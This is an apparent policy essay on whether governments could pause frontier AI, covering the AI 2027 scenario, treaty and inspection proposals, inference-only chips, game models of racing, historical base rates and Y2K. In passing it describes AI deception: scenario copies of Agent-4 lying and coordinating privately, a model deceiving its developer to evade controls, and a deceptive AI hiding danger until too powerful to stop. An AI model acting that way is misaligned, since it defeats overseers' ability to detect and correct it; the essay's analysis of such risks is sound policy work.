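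In the slowdown ending of TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), OpenBrain cuts the private channel between copies of Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. They question isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies, and the company shuts the model down. Its replacement reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president closes the next five American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. In December China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, and agree on none of them. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a model that is both capable and aligned. The United States makes a deal with China only later, when both have superintelligence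 and the Chinese system is weaker.

So even the good ending contains no international halt, and it depends on many things going right. Researchers have to catch Agent-4, although Kokotajlo and his co-writers think it very plausible that they would not. The committee has to vote against its own interest, since its members, according to AI 2027's summary, stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. Rival companies have to give up their computing power for token payments without suing, China must not attack, and nobody in charge can use the AI to seize power, though several people consider it. Above all, researchers have to solve the technical problem within about three months. If that took three years, OpenBrain's extra computing power might not be enough to keep it ahead, and the United States would need the pause that its diplomats had failed to negotiate. An appendix to the scenario says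 that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

### Agreements to stop

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the plan's authors, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

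Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections cannot settle which country keeps the lead in AI. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. The terms that would attract Beijing would therefore repel Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The Baruch Plan faced much the same problem in 1946. Friedman grants that both governments could reasonably fear losing control of AI. His objection would weaken if that fear came to outweigh their concern about each other, but nothing in the inspection scheme would bring this about.

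MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch" in advance, the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development, and use it if they ever have the political will. The stop itself, called a "Halt", would last until researchers were justifiably confident that development could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades. People who don't want a halt now could still support building the Off Switch, since the ability to monitor AI projects would also help against terrorism.

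Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives: an American national project to win the race, light regulation, and countries threatening to sabotage each other. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a Halt, medium under threats of sabotage, and high under a national project or light regulation. They also rate a Halt as the least likely of the four to lead to war. These ratings seem to describe a halt that governments have already put in place, so they are little help in judging the danger of trying to impose one on a country that refuses.

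*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists research questions, but MIRI has since written treaty language. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model and restrict research that advances dangerous capabilities. People could keep using today's safe applications. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. MIRI describes its numerical limits as guesses and suggests keeping such details out of the treaty, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did by having each country negotiate its inspections separately with the IAEA. The draft assumes that major governments have already recognised the danger.

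An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT and said that hardly anyone had tried to write a concrete proposal. That is no longer true. In Kingdon's terms, advocates have at least part of a policy ready, although a nonprofit's text is still far from one that governments have negotiated.

The case for a treaty is also less developed than the case for alarm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues far less fully for two claims that governments would also have to accept: that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, and that they must adopt one now. The paper also quotes a treaty article under which members would ban superintelligence at home and would assist, or at least not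 impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent outsiders from building it. The members would have to decide how much force counts as reasonable.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacks the comparison with the NPT. It points out that four countries beyond the original five have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty's ratification, and argues that most American allies held back because the United States promised to defend them. The count is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. The point about allies is stronger but less relevant to a halt. Other countries wanted protection because the NPT let five countries keep a weapon that everyone else had to do without, whereas nobody would have superintelligence under a halt.

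### Checking that nobody is training

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development but said a pause would be hard to enforce. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the company said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful view of whether rivals can check each other, citing the 1987 agreement between the two Cold War powers to allow inspections of their missile sites. Inspecting AI chips would be harder than inspecting missiles, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

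In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed to remove this ambiguity by changing the chips. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two members of the group at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. The new chips would leave out or restrict operations needed for training, which adjusts a model's weights, and manufacturers could design them to run only approved models. Businesses would keep the AI they already had, but nobody could efficiently train a better one. The pause would last about ten years.

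A few governments could control the supply of new chips, because few companies can make the necessary equipment. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, notes that only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm. *AI breakout time* adds that a sale of $400 million is much easier to trace than one of $40,000. Existing chips would be harder to control, because governments would have to find and register most of them, using sales and tax records, and verify that nobody was training AI on them until inference-only chips could replace them.

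Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To go well beyond it, a cheat would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. This is a good answer to Anthropic's worry for now, but the number of chips needed will fall as training methods improve. A forbidden run that takes 300,000 chips today would take about 8,500 in ten years if better methods cut the requirement by 30% a year. If they halved it every year, the run would take about 300 chips and be much easier to hide. Eichengreen and his co-writers accept that how long the pause could last depends on how fast methods improve. A pause would probably slow these improvements, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but people could still think of better methods.

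*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that other changes could make a halt impossible to verify. Chips are spreading to smaller countries through smuggling and legal sales. Researchers are learning to split a training run across many small sites, and companies are trying to automate AI research itself. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments might discover the limit only after passing it. If the paper is right, a halt will get harder to enforce while advocates wait for an event that would make people want one.

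Fithian and Holliday consider only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but suggests it could change quickly if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure. The most technical of these plans therefore depends on something like a warning shot.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

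Countries might also slow each other down without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. A government that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage would sabotage the rival's AI project, and governments would hold back because they expect this. The plan doesn't require an accident to prompt it, or inspectors, since spies would monitor rival projects.

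Barnett and Scher think such a standoff would be hard to keep stable. Security at AI projects would have to keep the technology from terrorists while still letting foreign governments see what was happening and interfere. This may be possible while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, but perhaps not later. They rate the risk of war as high. The officials in *AI 2027* also consider sabotaging the Chinese project, but regard it as extreme because it would probably require physical strikes. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, so they have a reason to be critical, but they also ask whether countries threatening one another in this way might eventually prefer a verified agreement, which would make sabotage a dangerous way of reaching a treaty.

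### What would set off a response

Existing laws define which AI incidents companies must report. These rules affect whether officials hear of a danger in time to consider a halt, though they do not trigger one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has happened. All four kinds of serious incident in the European law require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one clear exception the paper found is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably have had to qualify under that exception.

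Waiting for harm makes little sense when a developer can see the danger but not its consequences. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but no way to learn what the person did next. Public health rules handle this better, since the International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

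Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria that include some triggers of this kind, such as loss of developer control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They tested the criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. An autonomous agent that pursued its own goals led only to an alert, and the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. So even rules designed to catch early signs can miss some of them.

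In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a "cultural plateau", in which people ban research into dangerous AI and enforce the ban for a long time. People are unlikely to support a ban unless they can see harm, so preventing small accidents might make a ban less likely and a final catastrophe more likely. The philosophers suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

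Sterri and Skjelbred reply in *Automation and Its Discontents* that it is doubtful whether it is morally permissible to allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that allowing harm would lead to a ban, because an accident would have to be large enough to alarm people but small enough to leave them able to act, and companies would describe it as a fixable fault. They add that a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

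Sterri and Skjelbred propose to rely on unemployment instead. If AI rapidly replaced workers in many countries, unions and threatened businesses could together demand an international ban on frontier research. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour movements have more members than AI safety groups. But the losses would have to come quickly, because otherwise governments could calm discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest, with some discomfort, that people who want a ban might oppose policies that soften the effects of automation. They admit that mass unemployment could also produce authoritarian governments and more people willing to misuse AI.

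A practical problem is that the plan needs some people to speed up automation while others organise its victims, and it would fail if the victims found out. The timing is also a problem. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before the most dangerous systems, because investors will stop paying for AI that doesn't earn money. But a company can earn money from older models while it uses the best ones for its own research. In *AI 2027*, a company does this, and American unemployment rises by only one percentage point in the year before the public hears of Agent-4, which would leave a labour movement little time to form.

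### Why a larger shared loss may not stop a race

Even a warning shot that convinces governments of the danger may not stop them from racing, according to the game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan. The full model also counts the cost of building and a share of the prize for the runner-up. Let V be the value of a safe system, p the probability that it is safe, D the loss each player suffers if it is not, I the cost of building it, and s the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. A player who expects its rival to build will want to build first if

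(1 − s)pV − (1 − p)D − I > spV − (1 − p)D.

The left side is the value of building first and the right side is the value of letting the rival do so. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, falls on both players whoever builds, so it cancels and leaves

(1 − 2s)pV > I.

To see the effect in numbers, let V be 100, p be 0.6, I be 6 and s be 0, so that the winner takes everything. Then compare a loss of 300 with one ten times as large:

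| | D = 300 | D = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Build first | −66 | −1,146 |
| Wait while the rival builds | −120 | −1,200 |
| Wait and nobody builds | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, building first scores 54 more than letting the rival build. A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of D from 300 to 3,000 would make the future look much worse without changing that difference. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players build even though they expect to lose by it. This region covers every prize worth between 10 and 210 when D is 300, and between 10 and 2,010 when D is 3,000.

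The bottom row of the table shows that the result depends heavily on what the rival does. Both players would do best if nobody built, but the inequality leaves out that possibility because Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead. He defends this assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models players who have not yet started racing. In that model, cooperation can last as long as the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of coming first.

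A small extension connects the two results. Let r be the probability that the rival will build if you wait. With s still at 0, waiting is worth −r(1 − p)D, so you should build only if

pV − I > (1 − r)(1 − p)D.

The catastrophe now cancels completely only when r is 1. With the numbers above, building is better if you think the rival is more than 55% likely to build when D is 300, or more than 95.5% likely when D is 3,000. A warning shot can therefore make a great difference to governments that are uncertain about each other, but none to those certain the race will continue. This suggests that an alarming incident would do more good after two countries had some means of restraining each other than before.

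### What verification and a joint stop change

Verification works by lowering r. If inspectors can show that a rival will be unable to build the system for years, the other side can wait until building is worthwhile on its own merits. A promise to stop that both sides believe has the same effect, as does a credible threat of sabotage. But accurate information can also raise r. Tan points out that if inspectors find one country close to finishing, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything. Inspections that slow a race early on would then speed it up near the end.

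Tan proposes making second place more attractive. In the example, the advantage of building first disappears once the runner-up is sure of 45% of the prize. Governments could promise this in a treaty that shares the profits from AI, but the winner would have an enormously powerful system and might not pay. Tan also considers making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. In his equations, a deposit of 135 would be enough in the example. Deposits suit companies better than countries, because no authority could collect the money from the United States or China.

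Verification that works at first may not keep working. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between the two countries and finds that it lasts only if each can respond in time when the other secretly advances. If both keep making chips during the pause, a secret project can move faster each year. Suppose a secret project would take 12 months with the computing power available on the first day, computing power doubles every year, and the other side needs four months to detect the project and respond. After about 19 months, the project could finish before the other side responded. If detection and response took one month, the agreement would be safe for two years longer. The inference-only proposal deals with this problem more directly, because computing power useful for training would shrink instead of growing.

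The same growth makes it dangerous to end a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an agreement could cause a very rapid burst of progress once it expired. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people remain exposed to the existing AI system in the meantime, and developers partly catch up afterwards. In its main example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.201 later. The benefit shrinks the longer developers wait to pause, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total risk. The exact month depends on the paper's assumptions, including one that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. But if the pattern is right, governments that waited for an unmistakable warning could pause too late and increase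 the risk.

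## What the cases share and why they give no base rate

Most plans for a halt assume that some event will eventually make governments want one. Past warnings are the obvious evidence on how likely that is. The table compares the seven main cases from earlier sections, leaving out the AI incidents of 2026 because it is too soon to know where they will lead.

| Case | Type of warning | Attribution | Harm across borders | Existing institution | Ready remedy | Rivalry | Outcome |
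|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Use in war | Clear | Yes | UN, too new to have expertise | Detailed plan by March 1946 | Intense | Arms race |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Demonstration | Clear | None | None for space | Only for more spending | Intense | New agencies and budgets |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' argument | No harm to attribute | None | National research funders | Containment, worked out in 1975 | Slight | Seven-month moratorium, then guidelines |
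| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Accident | Clear | None | IAEA and American regulator | Better training and controls | Slight | National reforms |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Measurement | Disputed until 1988 | Mostly in the future | UNEP | Partial | Mainly commercial | Binding cuts in 28 months, later a ban |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident | Clear within days | Yes | IAEA | Duty to warn neighbours | Cold War, easing | Two conventions in five months |
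| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic | Origin unsettled | Yes | WHO | Vaccines within a year | US and China | Amended regulations in 2024, new agreement not yet open for signature |

Several entries are judgement calls. For instance, the virus that caused COVID-19 is known, so someone who cared only about that could call the attribution clear.

### Five proposed conditions

The newsletter study that credited the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl conventions proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning: a body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are compatible, and a workable solution is available. The study presents these as a rough map, not as a way to predict outcomes.

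Most of the cases in the table fit the pattern. Chernobyl came close to meeting all five conditions. Sputnik met only one, in that nobody doubted who had launched it. A detailed plan soon followed Hiroshima, but the two governments that mattered most were rivals. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad. COVID-19 met three, but people disputed the origin of the virus and the United States and China were at odds. The resulting agreements came slowly.

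The ozone case produced the strongest treaty but fits the conditions badly. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not settled what caused the hole, good substitutes existed mainly for spray cans, and the European Community had been resisting deep cuts for months. Three Mile Island arguably met more of the conditions. Its cause was clear, the IAEA existed, engineers knew how to fix the faults, and no government stood to lose from safer reactors. So meeting more of the conditions doesn't necessarily lead to a stronger response. Treating harm across borders as essential and the other conditions as merely helpful could explain this, but that would mean choosing the weights after seeing the results.

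Recombinant DNA is the other case that is hard to fit to the theory. No treaty followed, as the theory predicts. But biologists in several countries stopped their experiments even though nothing had gone wrong, no harm had crossed a border, and nobody had yet worked out the remedy. The case therefore counts against the theory if the outcome to be explained is restraint rather than a treaty.

The condition about compatible interests is also close to circular, because historians infer that governments' interests were compatible partly from the fact that the governments agreed. In January 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union had just backed a UN commission on atomic energy, an observer could reasonably have called the politics favourable.

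Seven cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter. Only the ozone hole, Chernobyl and COVID-19 combined harm across borders with an existing expert body, and only those three led to a binding international agreement within six years. That match could be due to chance. Five conditions yield 15 rules that use one or two of them, and there are 35 ways to choose three cases out of seven. If each rule picked three cases at random, independently of the others, at least one of the 15 would match the outcomes about 35% of the time. The two-condition rule also fails for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which is not in the table. Ebola spread across West Africa, and WHO already existed, but governments adopted no new binding agreement in response.

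### Counting agreements

To get a base rate from the table, one must first decide what counts as a success. Three reasonable definitions give different answers:

| Definition of success | Cases that qualify | Count | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding international agreement within three years | Ozone, Chernobyl | 2 of 7 | 33% | 11–60% |
| Binding international agreement within six years | Ozone, Chernobyl, COVID-19 | 3 of 7 | 44% | 19–71% |
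| Binding international limits on the technology itself within six years | Ozone | 1 of 7 | 22% | 5–47% |

COVID-19 qualifies because of the amended health regulations, not the unsigned Pandemic Agreement.

The estimates start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before one looks at the cases. If *k* of *n* cases are successes, the probability density of the true rate *p* is then proportional to

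*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and the average of that distribution is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For two successes in seven cases, this gives 3/9, or 33%. That is slightly above the raw share of 29% because a uniform prior pulls estimates from small samples towards one half.

The interval comes from a property of this distribution. The probability that *p* is below some value *x* equals the chance of at least *k* + 1 successes in *n* + 1 trials, if each trial succeeds with probability *x*. Here, the chance of at least three successes in eight trials is 5% when *x* is about 0.11 and 95% when *x* is about 0.60, so 90% of the probability lies between those two values.

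Small changes in the rules change the estimates a lot. With a ten-year limit, Sputnik would also count as a success because of the 1967 treaty on weapons in orbit, and the estimate would rise to 5/9, or 56%. If the ozone case were dated from 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their theory, the treaty would have taken 13 years and the estimate in the first row would fall to 22%. The estimates also depend on the prior. A sceptic whose earlier beliefs were equivalent to one success and nineteen failures would, after seeing two successes in seven cases, estimate 3/27, or 11%.

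The count also assumes that the warning caused the agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, denied that the ozone hole led to the agreement there. If he was right, the first row loses one of its two successes and the last row loses its only one.

### Why the interval is still too narrow

An interval of 11% to 60% is wide enough to be nearly useless, but it allows for only one source of error, the luck of the draw in a small random sample. Nobody drew these seven cases at random. They are here because people who write about AI and technology policy keep returning to them, and a warning that changed the world is easier to remember than one that came to nothing. Suppose that 10% of warnings lead to an agreement, and that writers are five times as likely to discuss those that do. The share of successes among the cases they discuss would then be

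(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9) = 36%.

The bias could also run the other way, since Hiroshima and COVID-19 would be famous whatever governments had done about them. The estimate also depends heavily on which cases are included, and both of the following additions are defensible. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came ten months before a treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005. Adding these two makes the count 4 of 9 and the estimate 45%. Adding instead Fukushima, Ebola and the ferret experiments with bird flu, none of which led to a binding agreement within three years, makes the count 2 of 10 and the estimate 25%.

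The cases also influenced one another. The failure of the Baruch Plan left room for a weaker atomic agency, and that agency drafted the Chernobyl conventions. Sputnik was frightening largely because of the arms race that had followed Hiroshima. Related cases carry less information than independent ones. If every pair of cases had a correlation of one sixth, the usual formula for effective sample size would give

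7 / (1 + 6 × 1/6) = 3.5.

The seven cases would then carry only as much information as three and a half independent ones, and the interval in the first row would widen to about 9–70%. The correlation of one sixth is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation from seven cases.

Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can influence what they enter. The doubtful claim that DuPont already had profitable substitutes, for example, makes the ozone case look better prepared than it was. If the United Nations had adopted Baruch's plan, writers might now say that a new international body and a report by first-rate scientists had made success likely. A fairer method would have people code each case from documents written before the outcome, without telling them which case it was, but almost any qualified person would recognise Hiroshima.

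Even a perfect sample of past cases might be a poor guide to AI. Developers replace their models every few months, so a treaty that took 28 months, as Montreal did, would arrive several generations after the model that caused the alarm. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is the whole business of some of the companies that a treaty would restrict. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and a government that depends on a technology has more to lose by limiting it. They also expect companies to release highly capable models openly. Anyone can copy such a model, whereas a country that wants reactors has to build each one. But the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, which makes AI easier to restrict than most chemicals. The 11–60% interval doesn't account for any of these differences, because it is calculated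 only from the number of cases (seven) and the number of successes (two).

### The year 2000 bug

A list of disasters and scares also tends to leave out warnings that people heeded. If a precaution works, the disaster never happens, and it is hard to tell whether it would have happened otherwise. The Y2K computer bug is the best-known example. Early programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might take 2000 for 1900. Nearly all programmers knew this would cause trouble, but most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s. They then spent about $300 billion worldwide, according to The Conversation, or an estimated $500 billion, according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001).

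Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Later that month, the people who had managed Y2K repairs for governments and large companies met in California to compare their experiences. Umpleby, who attended, reports that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly and 4% caused a significant interruption. Some attendees had not expected major disruption, but none had expected less disruption than occurred.

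The quiet New Year cannot show by itself whether the repairs were necessary. Suppose a quiet night was 95% likely if the bug was serious and people had repaired it well, and 99% likely if the bug had never been serious. Someone who started at 50% for each explanation would then put the first at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or 49%. The Canberra Times reported that advocates and critics of the spending have both cited the lack of disruption in their favour.

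Better evidence would come from places that made few repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that there were many such places and that they had no more trouble than others. Italy started late and repaired only critical systems, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing. He concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

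Quiggin also thinks people could have known this in advance. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, because many accounting systems would already be handling dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so he thinks the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. That is too confident, because even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. By Gartner's proportions, three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000, which could be serious if one of them was a power grid.

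The comparison with unprepared countries is also less clear than it seems. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with important utilities, they said they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby explains that multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers and apparently never told the government. In Russia and Ukraine, the systems that monitored nuclear reactors could not handle the new date. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment, and operators ran some other power stations by hand. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that late starters copied solutions from early ones, and that many organisations just set their clocks back. It also warns that official records missed many failures. For example, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents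 to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

Both sides seem to be partly right. More than 70% of companies told surveys before the New Year that they had already had Y2K failures, so the bug was real. But the public noticed almost none of these failures, which supports Quiggin's advice for ordinary businesses. Some of the alarm was also badly exaggerated. Experts had predicted that 2–3% of chips built into machinery would fail, and tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. We can infer little from this about whether it would have been wise to wait for failures in reactor monitors.

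The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that American spending on the problem, about $100 billion, was justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That could be true even if much of the spending turned out to be unnecessary. No government seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards, and Australia's account of its programme was 17 pages long. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

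Umpleby called Y2K a large-scale social experiment because so many societies faced the same threat at the same time. The experiment would have been much better if organisations had left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired. Without such a comparison, a precaution that works can damage the reputation of those who urged it. Newsday notes that much of the public came to regard Y2K as a joke or a hoax, despite hundreds of incidents. If AI companies slowed down and no catastrophe followed, critics could likewise say there had never been any danger.

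Y2K also shows a weakness in counting treaties. Umpleby considers the response to Y2K the largest example of peacetime cooperation in history, but it involved no binding treaty, so it would count as a failure in every row of the calculation and lower the first estimate from 33% to 30%. It is still a weak precedent for restraint, because nobody had to give up a technology they wanted. Repairs usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's operating revenue, and each organisation that made them protected itself.

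### Alleged false alarms

The opposite worry is that governments often act on warnings that turn out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency tried to find out how common this is. Its first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases of governments acting too late. The editors had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but none of the suggestions seemed suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions Y2K as a possible subject for later study. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, which did not include Y2K.

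They defined a false alarm narrowly. The authorities must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To find candidates, they searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels. Where there were none, they turned to national agencies, and failing that to journal articles. The 88 cases divide as follows:

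| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

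The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox had already made that objection to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that the earlier version called many uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, and in some cases treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Such a method could classify an imaginary risk as real, and would then find few false alarms however many there were.

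In an article for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, objected that the definition of a false alarm excludes any scare that never led to regulation, however baseless. The article wrongly says the review treated the evidence on the MMR vaccine as unsettled, but the vaccine does illustrate the problem. Large studies found no link with autism, and British vaccination rates fell anyway because parents were frightened. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of regulation, but it would be a mistake in a study of how societies respond to warnings, because customers and companies may act on them as well as lawmakers.

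The headline figure also depends on the denominator. Four out of 88 is about 5%. Counting only false alarms and risks that turned out to be real, it is 4 out of 32, or 13%. If all 32 unsettled cases had involved regulation and proved harmless, it would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. None of these is a rate for warnings in general, because the 88 are cases that somebody had already complained about, and most came from a few books. The agency's two volumes also cannot show that ignored warnings outnumber false alarms, because the editors chose the ignored warnings to fit their subject, while the false alarms came from other people's accusations.

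The swine flu case shows how an apparent base rate can mislead. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the 1918 influenza, and one of them died. Officials had noticed that epidemics came in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, which suggested that another was due by the end of the decade. They also believed that every new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received it, some people died because of the programme, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was understandable given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus began to spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

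## How forecasts, exercises and surveys test claims about a response

Seven past cases are too few to show how governments would respond to a frightening AI incident, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some collect forecasts, which are probabilities people write down before they know the outcome. Some run tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials or executives and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Others run survey experiments, which show an alarming account to randomly chosen people and compare their opinions with those of people who did not see it. Only the forecasts can be checked against what real governments do, and many of the forecasts most important to arguments about warning shots will never be scored.

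### What counts as a yes

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people give probabilities for questions whose rules state in advance what would count as a yes. By late July, 820 people had answered *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. A Manifold betting market on the same question gives the rules. A law or executive order must impose "at least one new AI safety requirement" on private companies that develop or deploy AI, and the requirement must depend on a model's general capability rather than a particular use. Compulsory risk assessments and incident reports would count, but rules about privacy, copyright or government purchasing would not.

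These details determined whether forecasters should count the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order set up a voluntary framework for security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Although the order concerned AI safety, it did not count because it required nothing.

Metaculus showed a 23% chance on 11 June. By 26 July, five days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, the figure was 21%. The small change might mean that forecasters did not expect the attack to produce a binding rule that year. But the number of forecasters had grown by only one since June, and many of the earlier forecasters may not have revisited their predictions.

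Similarly worded forecasting questions can get very different probabilities, so people can cite whichever forecast suits their argument. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty by 2030 and a 70% chance that they would by 2040. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, the figures were 20% and 37%. Some gap makes sense because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, but different people may also have answered the two questions.

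The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, but the order did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

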